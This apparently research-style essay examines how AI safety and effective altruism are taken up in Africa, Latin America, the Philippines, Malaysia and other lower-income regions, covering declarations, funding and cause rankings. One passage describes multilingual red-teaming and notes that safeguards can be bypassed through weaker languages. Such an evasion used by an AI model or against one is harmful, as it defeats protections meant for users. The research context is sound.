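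Very few people in Africa seem to work on AI safety full-time. The forum post *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* claims that those working on it there "can be counted on two hands", and that most do so alongside other jobs, with almost no funding. The African agenda alone has 25 authors, so the post must be using a narrower definition of safety.

Gebru comes closest to rejecting the risk, because she sees talk of safety as a way for AI developers to avoid accountability. Atuire takes the risk seriously but doesn't want it to come first, and the African agenda gives it little space. ILINA's researchers and the Nigerian organiser accept the risk and the need to work on it now. One person can combine these positions. Abungu, for example, signed the African agenda, coordinates ILINA's work on AI safety, and studies discrimination by algorithms.

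## How have researchers in Latin America responded?

In 2023, AI researchers and other specialists from Latin America issued a declaration that lists discrimination, job losses and dependence on foreign technology as risks but doesn't mention extinction. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a Spanish-speaking organisation that grew out of effective altruism, works on catastrophic risks from AI but mostly presents them to governments as part of ordinary disaster planning. Neither the declaration nor ORCG represents the region's researchers as a whole, and the published results of the two large surveys of AI researchers don't include separate figures for Latin America.

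### The Montevideo Declaration

The declaration came out of Khipu, a meeting of the region's AI researchers in Montevideo, Uruguay, in March 2023. More than 100 experts backed it, according to Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital-rights group. They included Luciana Benotti of the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, Sandra Avila of the University of Campinas in Brazil and María Inés Fariello of the University of the Republic in Uruguay.

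The signatories are worried about several things:

- AI systems may reinforce stereotypes and deepen inequality.
- Workers may lose their jobs or end up in more precarious ones.
- Developers may ignore Latin American cultures when they design and train models.
- The region may supply only raw data and low-value labelling work, while others do the research.
- AI may damage the environment.

The signatories' reasons are human rights, cultural diversity and national sovereignty. They write that a technology has no social value if it makes tasks easier for a few people while putting the dignity of many others at high risk. On this principle, it matters who benefits and who bears the risks, as well as how large the total benefit is. The principle is also a reason to object if a few companies risk everyone's lives to build superintelligence, but the signatories don't draw that conclusion.

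The declaration doesn't mention extinction, but this is weak evidence that its signatories dismiss the danger. It is dated 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and more than two months before hundreds of scientists and executives publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known scientists warning about loss of control, signed both the declaration and the later statement. His example shows that a person can support the declaration and also fear extinction, but he works in California, so we can't infer from it what Benotti or Avila thinks. The signatories also want ways to detect unacceptable risks early and even suspend the technologies that cause them, which could apply to a system that might escape human control.

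Governments have since borrowed from the declaration. Their *Declaración de Santiago* of October 2023 cites it in a footnote and repeats its language about respecting cultural differences and not deepening inequality. They also relied on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so they might have written something similar anyway. Ministers at the Ministerial Summit on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean later issued the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), which has almost the same name as the original declaration and also emphasises human rights, democracy and dignity.

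### Disaster planning

ORCG began as a website by people from the Spanish-speaking effective altruism community and hired a team in early 2023. Its board consisted of Jaime Sevilla, who directs the AI research group Epoch, and Juan García, who works on feeding people after global disasters. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) lists seven team members, of whom four were Colombian, two Mexican and one Spanish. They included an anthropologist, a geologist, a food engineer and two lawyers, but no computer scientist. The team's choices therefore show how policy specialists argue for working on AI risk, which might differ from how AI researchers in Bogotá would argue for it.

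ORCG gives three main reasons for working on catastrophes in its theory of change, a Spanish-language document about how its work should lead to results. First, no country can protect all of humanity alone, so each has to prepare to protect its own citizens. Second, some countries in the region have unusual advantages or weaknesses. If a nuclear war filled the sky with soot, for example, Argentina and Uruguay could probably still feed themselves and might have food left over for others. Central and South America are also among the places where new infectious diseases are most likely to appear. Third, most organisations working on these risks are in English-speaking countries or in central and northern Europe, so a new organisation is likely to achieve more in a neglected region.

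These reasons are recognisably effective-altruist, especially the appeal to neglectedness. But they don't depend on how many people might live in the far future, and the theory of change doesn't mention longtermism. An Argentine official who cares only about Argentines could accept the case for storing food.

The argument from neglect is less convincing for AI. Latin America may have few organisations working on AI risk because its governments have little influence over the companies that build the most advanced models. ORCG's choices fit this explanation. Its first AI project was about regulation in Spain, and in 2024 its AI work included the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice, according to its review of the year. It has done more of its work on nuclear winter and pandemics in Latin America.

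ORCG's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* makes proposals about AI for the region. It covers the misuse of AI by terrorists and authoritarian states, as well as systems that developers can't align with their wishes and that might cause a catastrophe on their own. Brazil, Chile, Argentina, Colombia and Peru had the best AI governance in the region, according to the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, but ORCG's staff found that none of the five had included AI in its disaster plans. They blame this partly on a bias towards familiar threats and short time horizons. Costa Rica wrote an emergency plan for cyberattacks only after one hit about thirty public institutions in 2022 and the government declared a state of emergency.

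Some of ORCG's remedies would also suit the Montevideo signatories. ORCG wants governments to check that software for managing hospital waiting lists doesn't discriminate, to track how automation affects unemployment and inequality, and to make companies fix or withdraw systems that pose unacceptable risks. The two groups have different reasons for their advice, but a ministry could follow much of both.

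ORCG also appeals to the region's diplomatic record. In 1967 the Treaty of Tlatelolco made Latin America the first large, densely populated region to ban nuclear weapons. In February 2023 nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean called for a binding international agreement on autonomous weapons. This record is a good reason to think that countries without dangerous technology can help to restrict it, though a government can more easily give up weapons it doesn't have than get another country to stop building AI.

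### Why ORCG says little about longtermism

In its first year, ORCG published a Spanish translation of Shulman and Thornley's paper, which argues that governments can justify preventing catastrophes without longtermism. The regional report also cites the paper to support the claim that extra spending on unlikely catastrophes can be better value than ordinary risk management.

The staff's advice on communication suggests why they chose this approach. In the theory of change, they warn that generic recommendations can backfire, and that adapting a message to another culture means changing how ideas are expressed, as well as translating them. In the regional report, ORCG advises connecting catastrophic risks to current events and immediate concerns, and being careful with extreme scenarios. Neither passage mentions longtermism, so it is only an inference that the staff avoid it because they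 expect officials to find it strange.

ORCG's staff don't seem to have rejected the philosophy. Answering questions about a funding proposal in 2023, they said that in the best case, risk managers in Spanish-speaking countries would learn "the importance of longtermism and global catastrophic risks". In the launch announcement, Sevilla and colleagues had cited the "most important century" essays, which were popular among effective altruists, to support their description of AI's risks. *Don't let other global catastrophic risks fall behind* (2024), which asked readers of the movement's forum for money, described ORCG as dedicated to "safeguarding humanity's future". The staff probably emphasise different reasons to different audiences, as many organisations do.

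Vasco Grilo, a reader of the launch announcement, did apply longtermist reasoning, estimating how much humanity's future potential would grow if a country fully prevented its own food shortages after a disaster that blocked sunlight. Brazil had the highest estimate in Latin America at 0.041%, followed by Mexico at 0.036% and Argentina at 0.026%. ORCG had chosen to begin with Argentina, partly because it could grow enough food to help other countries. The estimates are too speculative to show that this was a mistake, but they show that longtermist reasoning could have changed ORCG's plans.

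ORCG's website also carries an open defence of longtermism, *La adolescencia de la humanidad*, though its author, Jon Rueda, is a Spanish philosopher. Rueda develops Ord's comparison of humanity to a teenager. Mammal species typically last about a million years and ours has existed for about 200,000, so on the scale of an 80-year human life we would be 16. He adds that humanity, like an emancipated minor, has no parents to set rules and must learn to govern itself. He thinks early extinction would be tragic in the way a young person's death is.

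The comparison is easier to grasp than 10¹⁶ future lives, but a teenager who dies loses a future she wanted, while people who are never born had no such wish. Rueda needs another reason to count their absence as a loss, and he takes one from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the missing lives would have been valuable.

Mónica Ulloa Ruiz, a Colombian anthropologist on ORCG's staff, was one of 18 people who signed Futerman, Beard and colleagues' *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), and she translated it into Spanish. The signatories want more dialogue with people who hold "non-Western ethical perspectives" and more opportunities for people outside the United States and northern Europe. They also want a few funders to have less control over which approaches get support. They argue, among other things, that people who disagree about why extinction matters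 can still agree on a policy to prevent it, and that a broader coalition has more political power.

A commenter objected that nobody wants every kind of diversity, since some popular non-Western views are hostile to gay people, and said the signatories should specify which views they want to include. Futerman accepted that the community needs limits and that they are hard to set. The statement does have this gap, but the objection doesn't affect the argument for coalitions, because two groups can support the same safety rule without agreeing on everything else. The signatories also said that they didn't all agree with every point, so Ulloa's signature doesn't show what she thinks of longtermism.

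ORCG may be more cautious than it needs to be. In the five-country experiment by Law and colleagues, Argentinians agreed with longtermist statements more than Britons did. But those participants were English-speaking members of the public answering a questionnaire, and a minister who has to find money for flood defences this year might be harder to persuade.

### Eating foreign ideas

*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* is a more personal account by a Brazilian who managed a programme on democracy and technology at the Oxford Internet Institute. When the writer began learning about AI safety, they wondered what it would mean for a Brazilian to work on existential risk in a way that meets the region's needs. The essay describes three approaches that people in Latin America have tried: joining institutions in rich countries, building separate Latin American models and computing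 centres, and adapting foreign ideas to local problems.

The writer prefers to adapt these arguments, and compares this to *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. Brazilian modernists in the 1920s used the word for devouring foreign culture and making it their own, rather than imitating or rejecting it. The writer accepts loss of control over AI as a central concern, but also takes seriously the criticism that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from people AI already harms.

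The writer tries to reconcile the two using gradual disempowerment, an idea that Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. Companies, governments and cultural institutions gradually replace people with AI, and people lose influence over these institutions as they become less necessary to them. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. The writer thinks Latin Americans will recognise this process because they have long worried about depending on foreign powers and losing the ability to make their own decisions.

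The two worries overlap but can call for different remedies. If Brazil built its own highly capable AI, it would depend less on American companies, but Brazilian firms and ministries could still use that AI to replace Brazilians. LatamGPT, an open model that a Chilean centre coordinates, is an attempt to reduce dependence. The writer found no systematic safety tests of it.

A better example of adaptation is MiJaBench, a test from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. It applies red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model break its rules, in English and Portuguese, with prompts aimed at different minority groups. The researchers found that how likely a model is to refuse a harmful request can depend heavily on which group the request targets. The writer argues that such work matters outside Brazil because safeguards that hold in English often fail in other languages, and anyone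 anywhere can use the weaker language to get around them. Concern about discrimination, catastrophic misuse or both could motivate this research.

The largest AI safety community in the region is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has a couple of hundred members and is connected with the University of Buenos Aires. It runs courses, a six-month scholarship and workshops where students reproduce recent safety papers in code. Members have published on overseeing AI systems and on monitoring the reasoning those systems write out. Students in Argentina will therefore work on the problems that effective altruists care about, but it is unclear whether longtermism attracted them or they simply found the technical problems interesting.

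In the Brazilian writer's account, money is a more obvious source of distrust than philosophy. The writer estimates that Coefficient Giving has spent roughly $800,000 to develop AI safety in the region, less than 0.25% of what it committed to AI safety worldwide in 2025 alone. It has still been the main funder there, and the writer thinks local institutions are reasonably wary of looking like "appendages of someone else's agenda". A university in São Paulo could turn down a grant for research that interests it, then struggle to find money at home because the national science councils fund AI in general but have no identifiable budget for safety.

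In April 2025, ORCG told effective altruists that it had money for its AI governance projects but might have to stop all its other work unless it raised at least $55,000 within a month.

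## How do effective altruism groups in poorer countries choose their causes?

ORCG worked on catastrophic risks from the start, but a typical local effective altruism group introduces people to the whole movement and has to choose which causes to recommend. Around 2020, organisers in Malaysia and the Philippines both took AI risk seriously but did not rank it first. In the Philippines the main obstacle was practical, since organisers thought members would have to move abroad to work on it. That obstacle has since shrunk. A handful of organisers made these decisions, so they are evidence of how active members think, but weak evidence of what AI researchers in either country think.

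### When the usual advice doesn't fit

Effective altruists' usual advice on giving and careers assumes a reader in a rich country. 80,000 Hours has aimed its career advice "primarily at those who live in rich, English-speaking countries". Brian Tan, a co-founder of EA Philippines, quoted this line in the group's report on 2020 and wrote that most members would have to study or work abroad to follow the advice. One reader of the movement's forum counted 15 jobs in low- and middle-income countries in the top category of 80,000 Hours' job board, compared with 336 in richer countries.

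The argument for giving abroad is also weaker in poorer countries. Groups in rich countries can tell people that their money does about 100 times as much good overseas. According to Eure's *Discussion notes on EA Philippines Q&A*, Tan said in a talk that the figure is only about five in the Philippines. In the forum discussion *Effective Altruism movement in LMIC and Africa*, a reader told an organiser that residents of poorer countries have less money to give but can influence their own governments in ways that people in rich countries can't.

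The following example is illustrative, and nearly all its numbers are invented. Suppose that a year's work by a safety researcher in California costs $150,000 and is worth 100 points. A computer science graduate in Manila earns $12,000 a year and has three options:

- She can give away a tenth of her salary. Her $1,200 pays for 0.8% of the researcher, which is worth 0.8 points.
- She can apply for jobs in California. If she has a 10% chance of getting both a job and a visa, this is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 points.
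- She can stay and advise a government agency on AI, which we'll suppose is worth 15 points.

An American graduate who earns $90,000 could give $9,000, worth 6 points. She needs no visa, so her chance of getting a job in California might be 40%, which makes applying worth 40 points. She should therefore apply, while the Filipino should perhaps stay at home, even though they share values and agree about the danger. The Filipino could also apply first and take the government job if she fails. That is worth 10 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.5 points, minus whatever she loses by spending years on applications or a doctorate.

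A donor might instead compare the cost per point. EA Philippines spent about $20,955 on one full-time post in the year to March 2025 (EA Philippines, 2025). If a donor paid our graduate that much to do the policy work, each point would cost about $1,400, slightly less than the $1,500 it costs in California. If her work were worth only 5 points, each would cost about $4,200. The comparison depends on how useful the work in Manila is, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

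### Two aims with one name

Organisers use the term "local priorities research" for finding out which problems people in one country should work on. It can include ranking causes, evaluating charities and looking for useful careers. The aim can be to do the most good in the world, using whatever advantages the country offers, or to do the most good for the country itself.

The two aims can lead to very different advice. A reader replying to Tan's 2020 *Feedback request on EA Philippines career advice research* suggested that Filipinos might reduce existential risk through diplomacy. Better trade and treaties could ease tensions between China and South-East Asia, which could make a war between China and the United States less likely and slow a race to build dangerous technology. A Filipino diplomat is better placed to do this than a programmer in London, and the whole world would benefit.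 Someone with the second aim might improve schools in Manila. In some places the aims coincide. Malaria prevention in Burkina Faso, for example, is probably among the best causes under either aim.

Some members object that the second aim abandons impartiality. A preliminary comparison suggests that health programmes are about ten times as cost-effective in Nigeria as in Colombia. If that is right, a Colombian who gives only to health charities at home does about a tenth of the good she could do by giving to health charities in Nigeria.

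In the forum discussion *Is region-level cause prioritization research valuable to spot promising long-term priority causes worldwide?*, one commenter would rather have 100 donors to the best causes anywhere than 500 donors to the best causes in their own country. Which group does more good depends on how much more effective the best causes anywhere are than the best local ones. If everyone gives the same amount and the gap is tenfold, the 100 donors do twice as much good as the 500. With Tan's fivefold gap for the Philippines, the two groups do the same amount of good.

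Defenders of the second aim reply that some resources can't be moved abroad. Tax rules may favour gifts to charities at home, and many people will only give there. Persuading such a person to choose a better local charity takes nothing away from anyone abroad. Local giving might also lead to giving abroad. During the pandemic, GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, raised $114.3 million for American families and $53.7 million for people in Africa. GiveDirectly says the American programme later brought it many more donations for people in extreme poverty overseas.

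The rise in donations is encouraging, though it could have had other causes. A group that concentrates on local problems also risks attracting members who care only about those problems and who might gradually change its purpose. The reply therefore works best for a group that already has enough people working on global problems.

### Can a region have a top cause of its own?

Some members doubt that ranking causes by region will turn up anything new. In the same discussion, a commenter listed the countries well placed to work on each of the movement's leading causes. The list gave the United States, China and Britain for general AI, and India and West African countries for food fortification. Each cause suited about five countries, often on different continents. The commenter concluded that important problems are rarely specific to one region, so a group that searches for a special national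 cause will probably fail.

Other readers offered counterexamples. Criminal justice reform, which Open Philanthropy funded in the United States, is especially pressing there because the country imprisons so many people. Someone from the Democratic Republic of Congo would know far better than an outsider how to contain an Ebola outbreak there, and the civil war in Cameroon needs people who understand it. The commenter agreed about wars.

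The original argument also draws its conclusion from causes the movement already knew about, a weakness that nobody mentioned. People in a few rich countries had identified most of those causes, so the list can't show what researchers in Cameroon would have found if asked.

This dispute matters less for AI risk, because an AI catastrophe would affect every country. A regional ranking is more useful for deciding whether people in Manila or Kuala Lumpur can do anything to reduce the risk.

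### How EA Malaysia ranked AI risk fourth

EA Malaysia's *Cause Prioritisation Report 2021* describes an attempt to rank causes from scratch. Malaysia is an upper-middle-income country, so its members have more options than people in most LMICs, but the team explained its method unusually fully. A few volunteers, including the organiser Yi-Yang Chua, worked on it for around two hours a week from July 2020 to March 2021. They borrowed much of the method from Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start charities, and simplified it:

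1. They listed 43 possible causes.
2. Each volunteer privately divided 100 points between possible criteria, and the team took the median for each. Neglectedness, cost-effectiveness and logistical difficulty received the most weight.
3. They scored all 43 causes on these three criteria without doing any research, kept the best 12 and merged overlapping ones, which left eight.
4. They chose 12 criteria for the final round. Nine concerned overall impact and together counted for 60% of the score. The other three were limits on scale, funding and talent, which counted for 40%.
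5. Each volunteer spent an hour reading about each cause and scored it on a five-point scale.
6. They discussed any scores that differed by more than two points, revised them if persuaded, and took the medians.

| Rank | Cause | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building the effective altruism community | 71.22% |
| 2 | Farmed land animals | 70.76% |
| 3 | Mental health | 70.56% |
| 4 | AI risks | 65.13% |
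| 5 | Financial literacy | 64.62% |
| 6 | Family planning | 61.17% |
| 7 | Farmed fish and other aquatic animals | 56.74% |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 39.25% |

AI risk scored about five points below mental health and half a point above financial literacy. Its score doesn't show how volunteers judged the risk of extinction, because Chua and colleagues defined "AI risks" to include harm from existing systems as well as from superintelligence. A volunteer who worried mainly about biased software could have given the cause a high score.

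The method also left little room for the longtermist argument. Of the movement's three usual criteria, neglectedness had its own score, and cost-effectiveness and logistical difficulty roughly covered tractability. But no criterion directly measured how many individuals a problem affects. The "scale limit" seems to have been about how far work on a cause could expand. Even if the method had scored the number affected, a problem affecting a million times as many people as another could have scored only a few points more on a five-point scale, so Greaves and MacAskill's huge population figures would have made almost no difference.

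The ranking also mixes the two aims. Work on AI risk could help everyone, while financial literacy and diversity are on the list because of conditions in Malaysia. The team writes that politicians there have often used race and religion to divide people.

Chua and colleagues said they had little confidence in the results. They thought another 40 hours of research had a 90% chance of removing at least one cause from the top eight. Tan asked in the comments why pandemic preparedness was missing if AI risk was included, and the team conceded that it might not have thought of enough causes. The volunteers published no reasons for individual scores, so readers cannot check why AI risk received 65%.

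Another reader, Jamie Harris, made the more basic criticism that the volunteers seemed to be redoing years of the movement's research in a few spare hours. Harris thought they would have learned more by taking the causes that effective altruists already recommend, adding a couple of others, and asking how promising each one was in Malaysia.

Chua agreed and added a note to the report advising other groups not to start with its method. The team had wanted to test the method and avoid missing a promising cause. Several volunteers also felt that the list should include causes the movement didn't recommend, so starting from scratch made agreement easier. Chua didn't think these were especially good reasons. When Harris asked which considerations differed in Malaysia, Chua couldn't name any significant ones.

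Harris's approach would save time, but it can only find causes that are already on the list or that someone happens to add. The Malaysian approach could find others, though an hour's reading per cause is unlikely to be enough.

Chua said that the group in Singapore had done something closer to what Harris suggested. Singapore is a rich country with a technology industry, so it serves here only as a comparison. An organiser there spent 106 hours on a guide to careers in AI alignment but only 12 on a basic ranking of causes, because the organiser was already convinced that AI risk and farm animals deserved priority. In Malaysia, the volunteers put building their own community first and wrote that their research had confirmed their initial intuition. Although the two groups used different methods, both reached roughly the conclusions they had started with.

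Chua also suggested that someone who wanted to work on AI and stay in Malaysia could turn foreign institutes' research on AI governance into recommendations for the Malaysian government, because those institutes have an advantage in doing the research itself.

### From a doctorate abroad to Saturdays in Manila

EA Philippines started with the global list of causes. In a draft article in April 2020, Tan described AI safety as a very pressing problem but did not recommend it as a career. He thought a Filipino would need a doctorate in computer science from a top university abroad, and he had never heard of a Filipino who had one. A few months later he found three Filipinos on LinkedIn who had studied or were studying for such doctorates, and he decided that "a select few" could work in the field. He based both judgments on whether Filipinos could get the training, not on longtermism.

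Tan also asked whether Filipinos should work on AI policy at home. The reader who had suggested diplomacy doubted this was important, because little AI research was happening in the Philippines.

The group's research on AI then largely stopped. Two student interns finished reports in August 2021, one on how to get a doctorate abroad and one on what five Filipino computer scientists thought about AI safety. The second could have been valuable evidence about researchers' opinions, but the group hadn't published either report by early 2022. In *EA Philippines’ achievements during our Community Building Grant*, Tan wondered whether supervising the interns had been a good use of his time. In September 2022 he noted in *Cause Prioritization and High-Impact Careers Research* (2020), the spreadsheet behind the group's recommendations, that nobody had updated it since December 2020.

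By 2022 the group was putting more emphasis on farm animals, health and mental health than groups abroad did. It featured longtermism "sometimes" and supported members interested in it. Tan's reason was comparative advantage. According to Eure's notes, he thought developing countries were better placed to work on near-term causes.

Tan himself then moved towards AI. In August 2023 he and others founded an organisation in Manila to train people in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. WhiteBox Research (2024) gives low living costs, widespread English and easy visas as reasons to build a safety community there. Some of the same local conditions had made the standard career advice hard to follow, but they are now treated as advantages. For example, it is easier for a foreign student to enter the Philippines than for a Filipino to enter the United States.

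WhiteBox also offered a way into AI safety research without a doctorate. Its first course lasted five months, took 10 to 15 hours a week and met mostly on Saturdays. It accepted 13 of 53 applicants, with an average age of 21, and ten of the 13 went on to the research phase. The average participant was neutral about becoming a safety researcher before the course, but after two months of training ranked it among their top three career plans. This was a small group of volunteers describing their plans to the people who taught them, but the result suggests that students will try AI safety without first being persuaded that it is the world's most important problem.

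A newer group at the University of the Philippines, AI Safety Diliman, presents AI safety as a national concern. In the announcement for its *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, the organisers write that the Philippines imports AI systems it doesn't control and has to live with the consequences, such as biased hiring software, election deepfakes and content moderation that misses local context. The group's supporters include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so a funder concerned with extinction is helping to pay for a programme that starts from present harms.

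AI safety groups have had modest access to government in the Philippines. In October 2024 a government technology institute supported an online discussion of whether AI safety is about existential risks or a "spectrum of risks", according to DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents virtual roundtable on Asia's perspective* (2024). One of AI Safety Diliman's speakers has lobbied the Philippine Congress on AI governance.

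EA Philippines' other causes have also continued. Its 2025 report lists AI safety among the fields in which members lead projects, but the three organisations it highlights work on mental health, maternal health and farm animals. Filipinos can now work on AI risk at home, but it is not clearly the group's first priority.

Some organisers now think it was a mistake to start from the global list, which Harris had criticised the Malaysians for ignoring. Sam Ackary, a former co-director of EA Philippines, criticises earlier Philippine work for relying on the list. In *Mapping the most neglected high impact opportunities in the Philippines*, she asked for $940 to look for causes it misses. She suspects that Filipinos already care about corruption, education and government but lack the support to work on them.

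Ackary plans 8 to 12 interviews, some with people outside the movement, and warns that choosing too many people close to it could make the findings "feel validating" without testing her idea. Her advisory group may add to this risk, since its roughly ten members have all founded projects while in EA Philippines.

### Colombia, India and African countries

Groups elsewhere have left less evidence of how they chose their causes. In Colombia, most members were interested in health and development at the time of Tan's talk, according to Eure's notes. If health programmes do ten times as much good in Nigeria as in Colombia, impartial Colombians have a strong reason to support health work abroad or to look for another cause where their country has an advantage. ORCG, whose staff is partly Colombian, chose the second option, and by 2025 AI had become a larger part of its work because it was short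 of money for other subjects.

The arguments lead to a different conclusion in India, where some states have as many people as a large African country and comparable poverty. An impartial donor might therefore choose the same health programmes as a patriotic one. A civil servant who improves a national policy there could affect hundreds of millions of people. This might help explain why India seemed to be an outlier in the 2024 EA Survey. It isn't clear whether Indian organisers changed their minds between 2024 and 2026, because it is hard to find an Indian group's published ranking of causes that includes AI risk.

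The same is true of African groups. The organiser who asked how to adapt the movement to Africa listed possible activities, including effective giving, careers and research. The only substantial reply didn't mention AI. The Nigerian organiser who defended longtermism does want African institutions to prepare for AI, but was writing as an individual. In much of the continent, malaria and other diseases are leading causes on both aims, so a group could rank AI risk below them without being parochial or doubting the danger.

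### Deferring to the global list

In a careers guide, members from India, Malaysia and Colombia say that newcomers in low- and middle-income countries often ask why they should care about suffering in other countries when there is so much poverty and disease in their own city. The guide still advises most people to build skills first, consider global problems before local ones, and work on a local problem only if they have a clear reason. The members expect research on local priorities to find little in small middle-income countries.

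They also warn readers not to defer too much to the movement's global priorities, which they describe as only its current best guesses. They add that white men from rich countries dominate its main organisations, and that this may lead the movement to overlook things. They want people from LMICs to join these organisations and help decide how they spend their money.

These two pieces of advice are hard to combine. An organisation that works on AI risk will probably hire applicants who already agree that the problem is important. An Indian graduate who has spent five years preparing for such a job has good reasons not to conclude that the organisation should work on something else. So the movement could become more diverse in nationality while its members' opinions stayed much the same.

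The guide reflects the views of people committed enough to the movement to write a long guide for it, and they disagreed about the best paths.

In 2020, deferring to the list could lead a Filipino student to global health, farm animals or AI, but 80,000 Hours now lists AI-focused careers first and puts most others under "other top paths". The list is still changing, and *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes adding the welfare of AI systems and the governance of space. Few groups in poorer countries have the staff to check each revision against local conditions, and a single check took EA Malaysia's volunteers eight months.

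## Does the philosophy itself decide who joins, or do money, jobs and reputation?

A shortage of paid posts is one explanation for why so few people outside the US and UK work on AI safety. Other explanations blame the longtermist philosophy, or the movement's reputation since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Prediction |
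|---|---|
| The philosophy | Students who hear a longtermist argument for AI safety join at a different rate from students who hear another argument for the same work. |
| The movement's reputation | Interest falls after November 2022 among people who know the movement, and recovers where organisations drop its name. |
| Money and jobs | People join when grants and posts appear and leave when they run out, whatever they think about future generations. |

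The philosophy could affect who joins, and so could money, jobs and reputation. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 computer science students. A tenth of them hear a serious case for AI safety, a fifth of those want to work on it, and a twentieth of those find a paid job, which leaves one researcher. Persuading everyone who heard the case would raise that number to five, while providing a job for everyone who already wanted one would raise it to 20. Nobody knows the real percentages, but a shortage of jobs could matter more than an unpopular philosophy.

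### How the community formed

In 2022, when Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was giving large sums to AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues began studying the field by looking at its grants. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and they argue that these activities reinforce each other. For example, a student might discuss Ord's *The Precipice* on a forum, find a job through 80,000 Hours, and post research that attracts the next student.

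This is better evidence of how the field formed than of why any individual joined it. Ahmed has also interviewed people in the field, and said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that not all of them believe in longtermism or call themselves effective altruists. Many seemed to want a community where others would take their worries about AI seriously. In 2019, while doing fieldwork in China, Ahmed met acquaintances from the San Francisco area who wore effective-altruist merchandise but said they just liked the community.

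Other people came for the money. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described computer science professors who used Future Fund money to take a semester off from teaching, thought of it as an ordinary grant, and didn't look into the ideas behind it.

The philosophy still mattered in these cases because it influenced the donor. A professor who never thinks about future generations may be working on AI safety only because a longtermist paid for it. Something similar may be happening in Latin America, where Coefficient Giving has been the field's main funder.

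Ahmed and colleagues did not compare people who joined with people who heard the same ideas and stayed away, so their study can't show why some people join and others don't. The typical recruit they describe is a student at an American university. They also wrote that AI safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts this description with a broader view of the field as preventing harm from AI in general. If we define the field by concern about long-term catastrophe, almost everyone in it will share that concern, and a researcher in Nairobi who tests chatbots for dangerous errors may not count.

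### Safety and ethics researchers seldom write together

Friends and supervisors could also decide who joins. Doctoral students often work on their supervisor's topic, and in most countries few supervisors work on AI safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety researchers co-author papers with people who study present harms such as bias.

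The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Keywords and a language model narrowed these to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and 609 papers matched both. Its analysis of who works with whom included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between two authors from the same field. If authors in two groups of these sizes chose each other at random, the figure would be about 50%. After five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the field labels at random.

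The divide is real but smaller than the 83.1% figure would indicate. That figure appears to leave out every collaboration with an author who has worked on both safety and ethics, since it can be calculated exactly from the rates for authors who worked only on safety (73.5%) and only on ethics (68.2%). Authors who had worked on both made up 51% of the network.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. With randomly assigned labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist in any network of the same shape.

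They conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. This may be true, but co-authorship records can't show what the barriers are. Safety and ethics researchers might disagree about the far future, apply to different funders, or have different technical skills. The study also doesn't compare countries. If the conclusion is right, a student in Dakar who joins an ethics group because it is the only one nearby may never work with a safety researcher, whatever she thinks of longtermism.

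### More applicants than places

In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that the MATS programme, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, had received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier. Its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. When a programme has far more applicants than places, a more attractive argument for AI safety will mostly increase the number of applicants who are rejected. Such an argument could still change who gets in, or persuade donors to pay for more places.

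Experienced people also have trouble entering the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals who had already decided they wanted to join. They had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and technology, and called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

Personal contacts make it easier to get a job. An independent researcher who was hiring told Transformer that it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a "random person from the internet". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly cites Ahmed and colleagues' study as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. This puts applicants in Lagos or Jakarta at a disadvantage, because so much of the field is in London and the San Francisco area. Effective altruism may help some of them become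 known through its conferences and forums.

The leaders of effective altruism don't seem to think safety researchers need to share its philosophy. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for the movement's main community-building organisations. They strongly agreed that AI safety should include many more people who are not into effective altruism, and that most outreach about AI should leave out the movement's ideas.

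They also estimated how valuable the same amount of outreach would be in different places, compared with the UK:

| Place | Median value |
|---|---|
| China | 2.0 |
| US East Coast | 1.5 |
| India | 1.4 |
| US West Coast | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 1.0 |

Most other countries in the question came slightly below the UK. The leaders evidently saw promising opportunities in China and India, but the question covered any kind of outreach, including on a single risk such as AI. A respondent might have chosen 2.0 for China because its AI companies are important, because few people work on safety there, or because Chinese students seemed receptive. So the figure doesn't show that recruiters expect longtermism to be popular in China. It doesn't refute Todd's advice against broad outreach there either, since quiet conversations with a few experts would also count as outreach.

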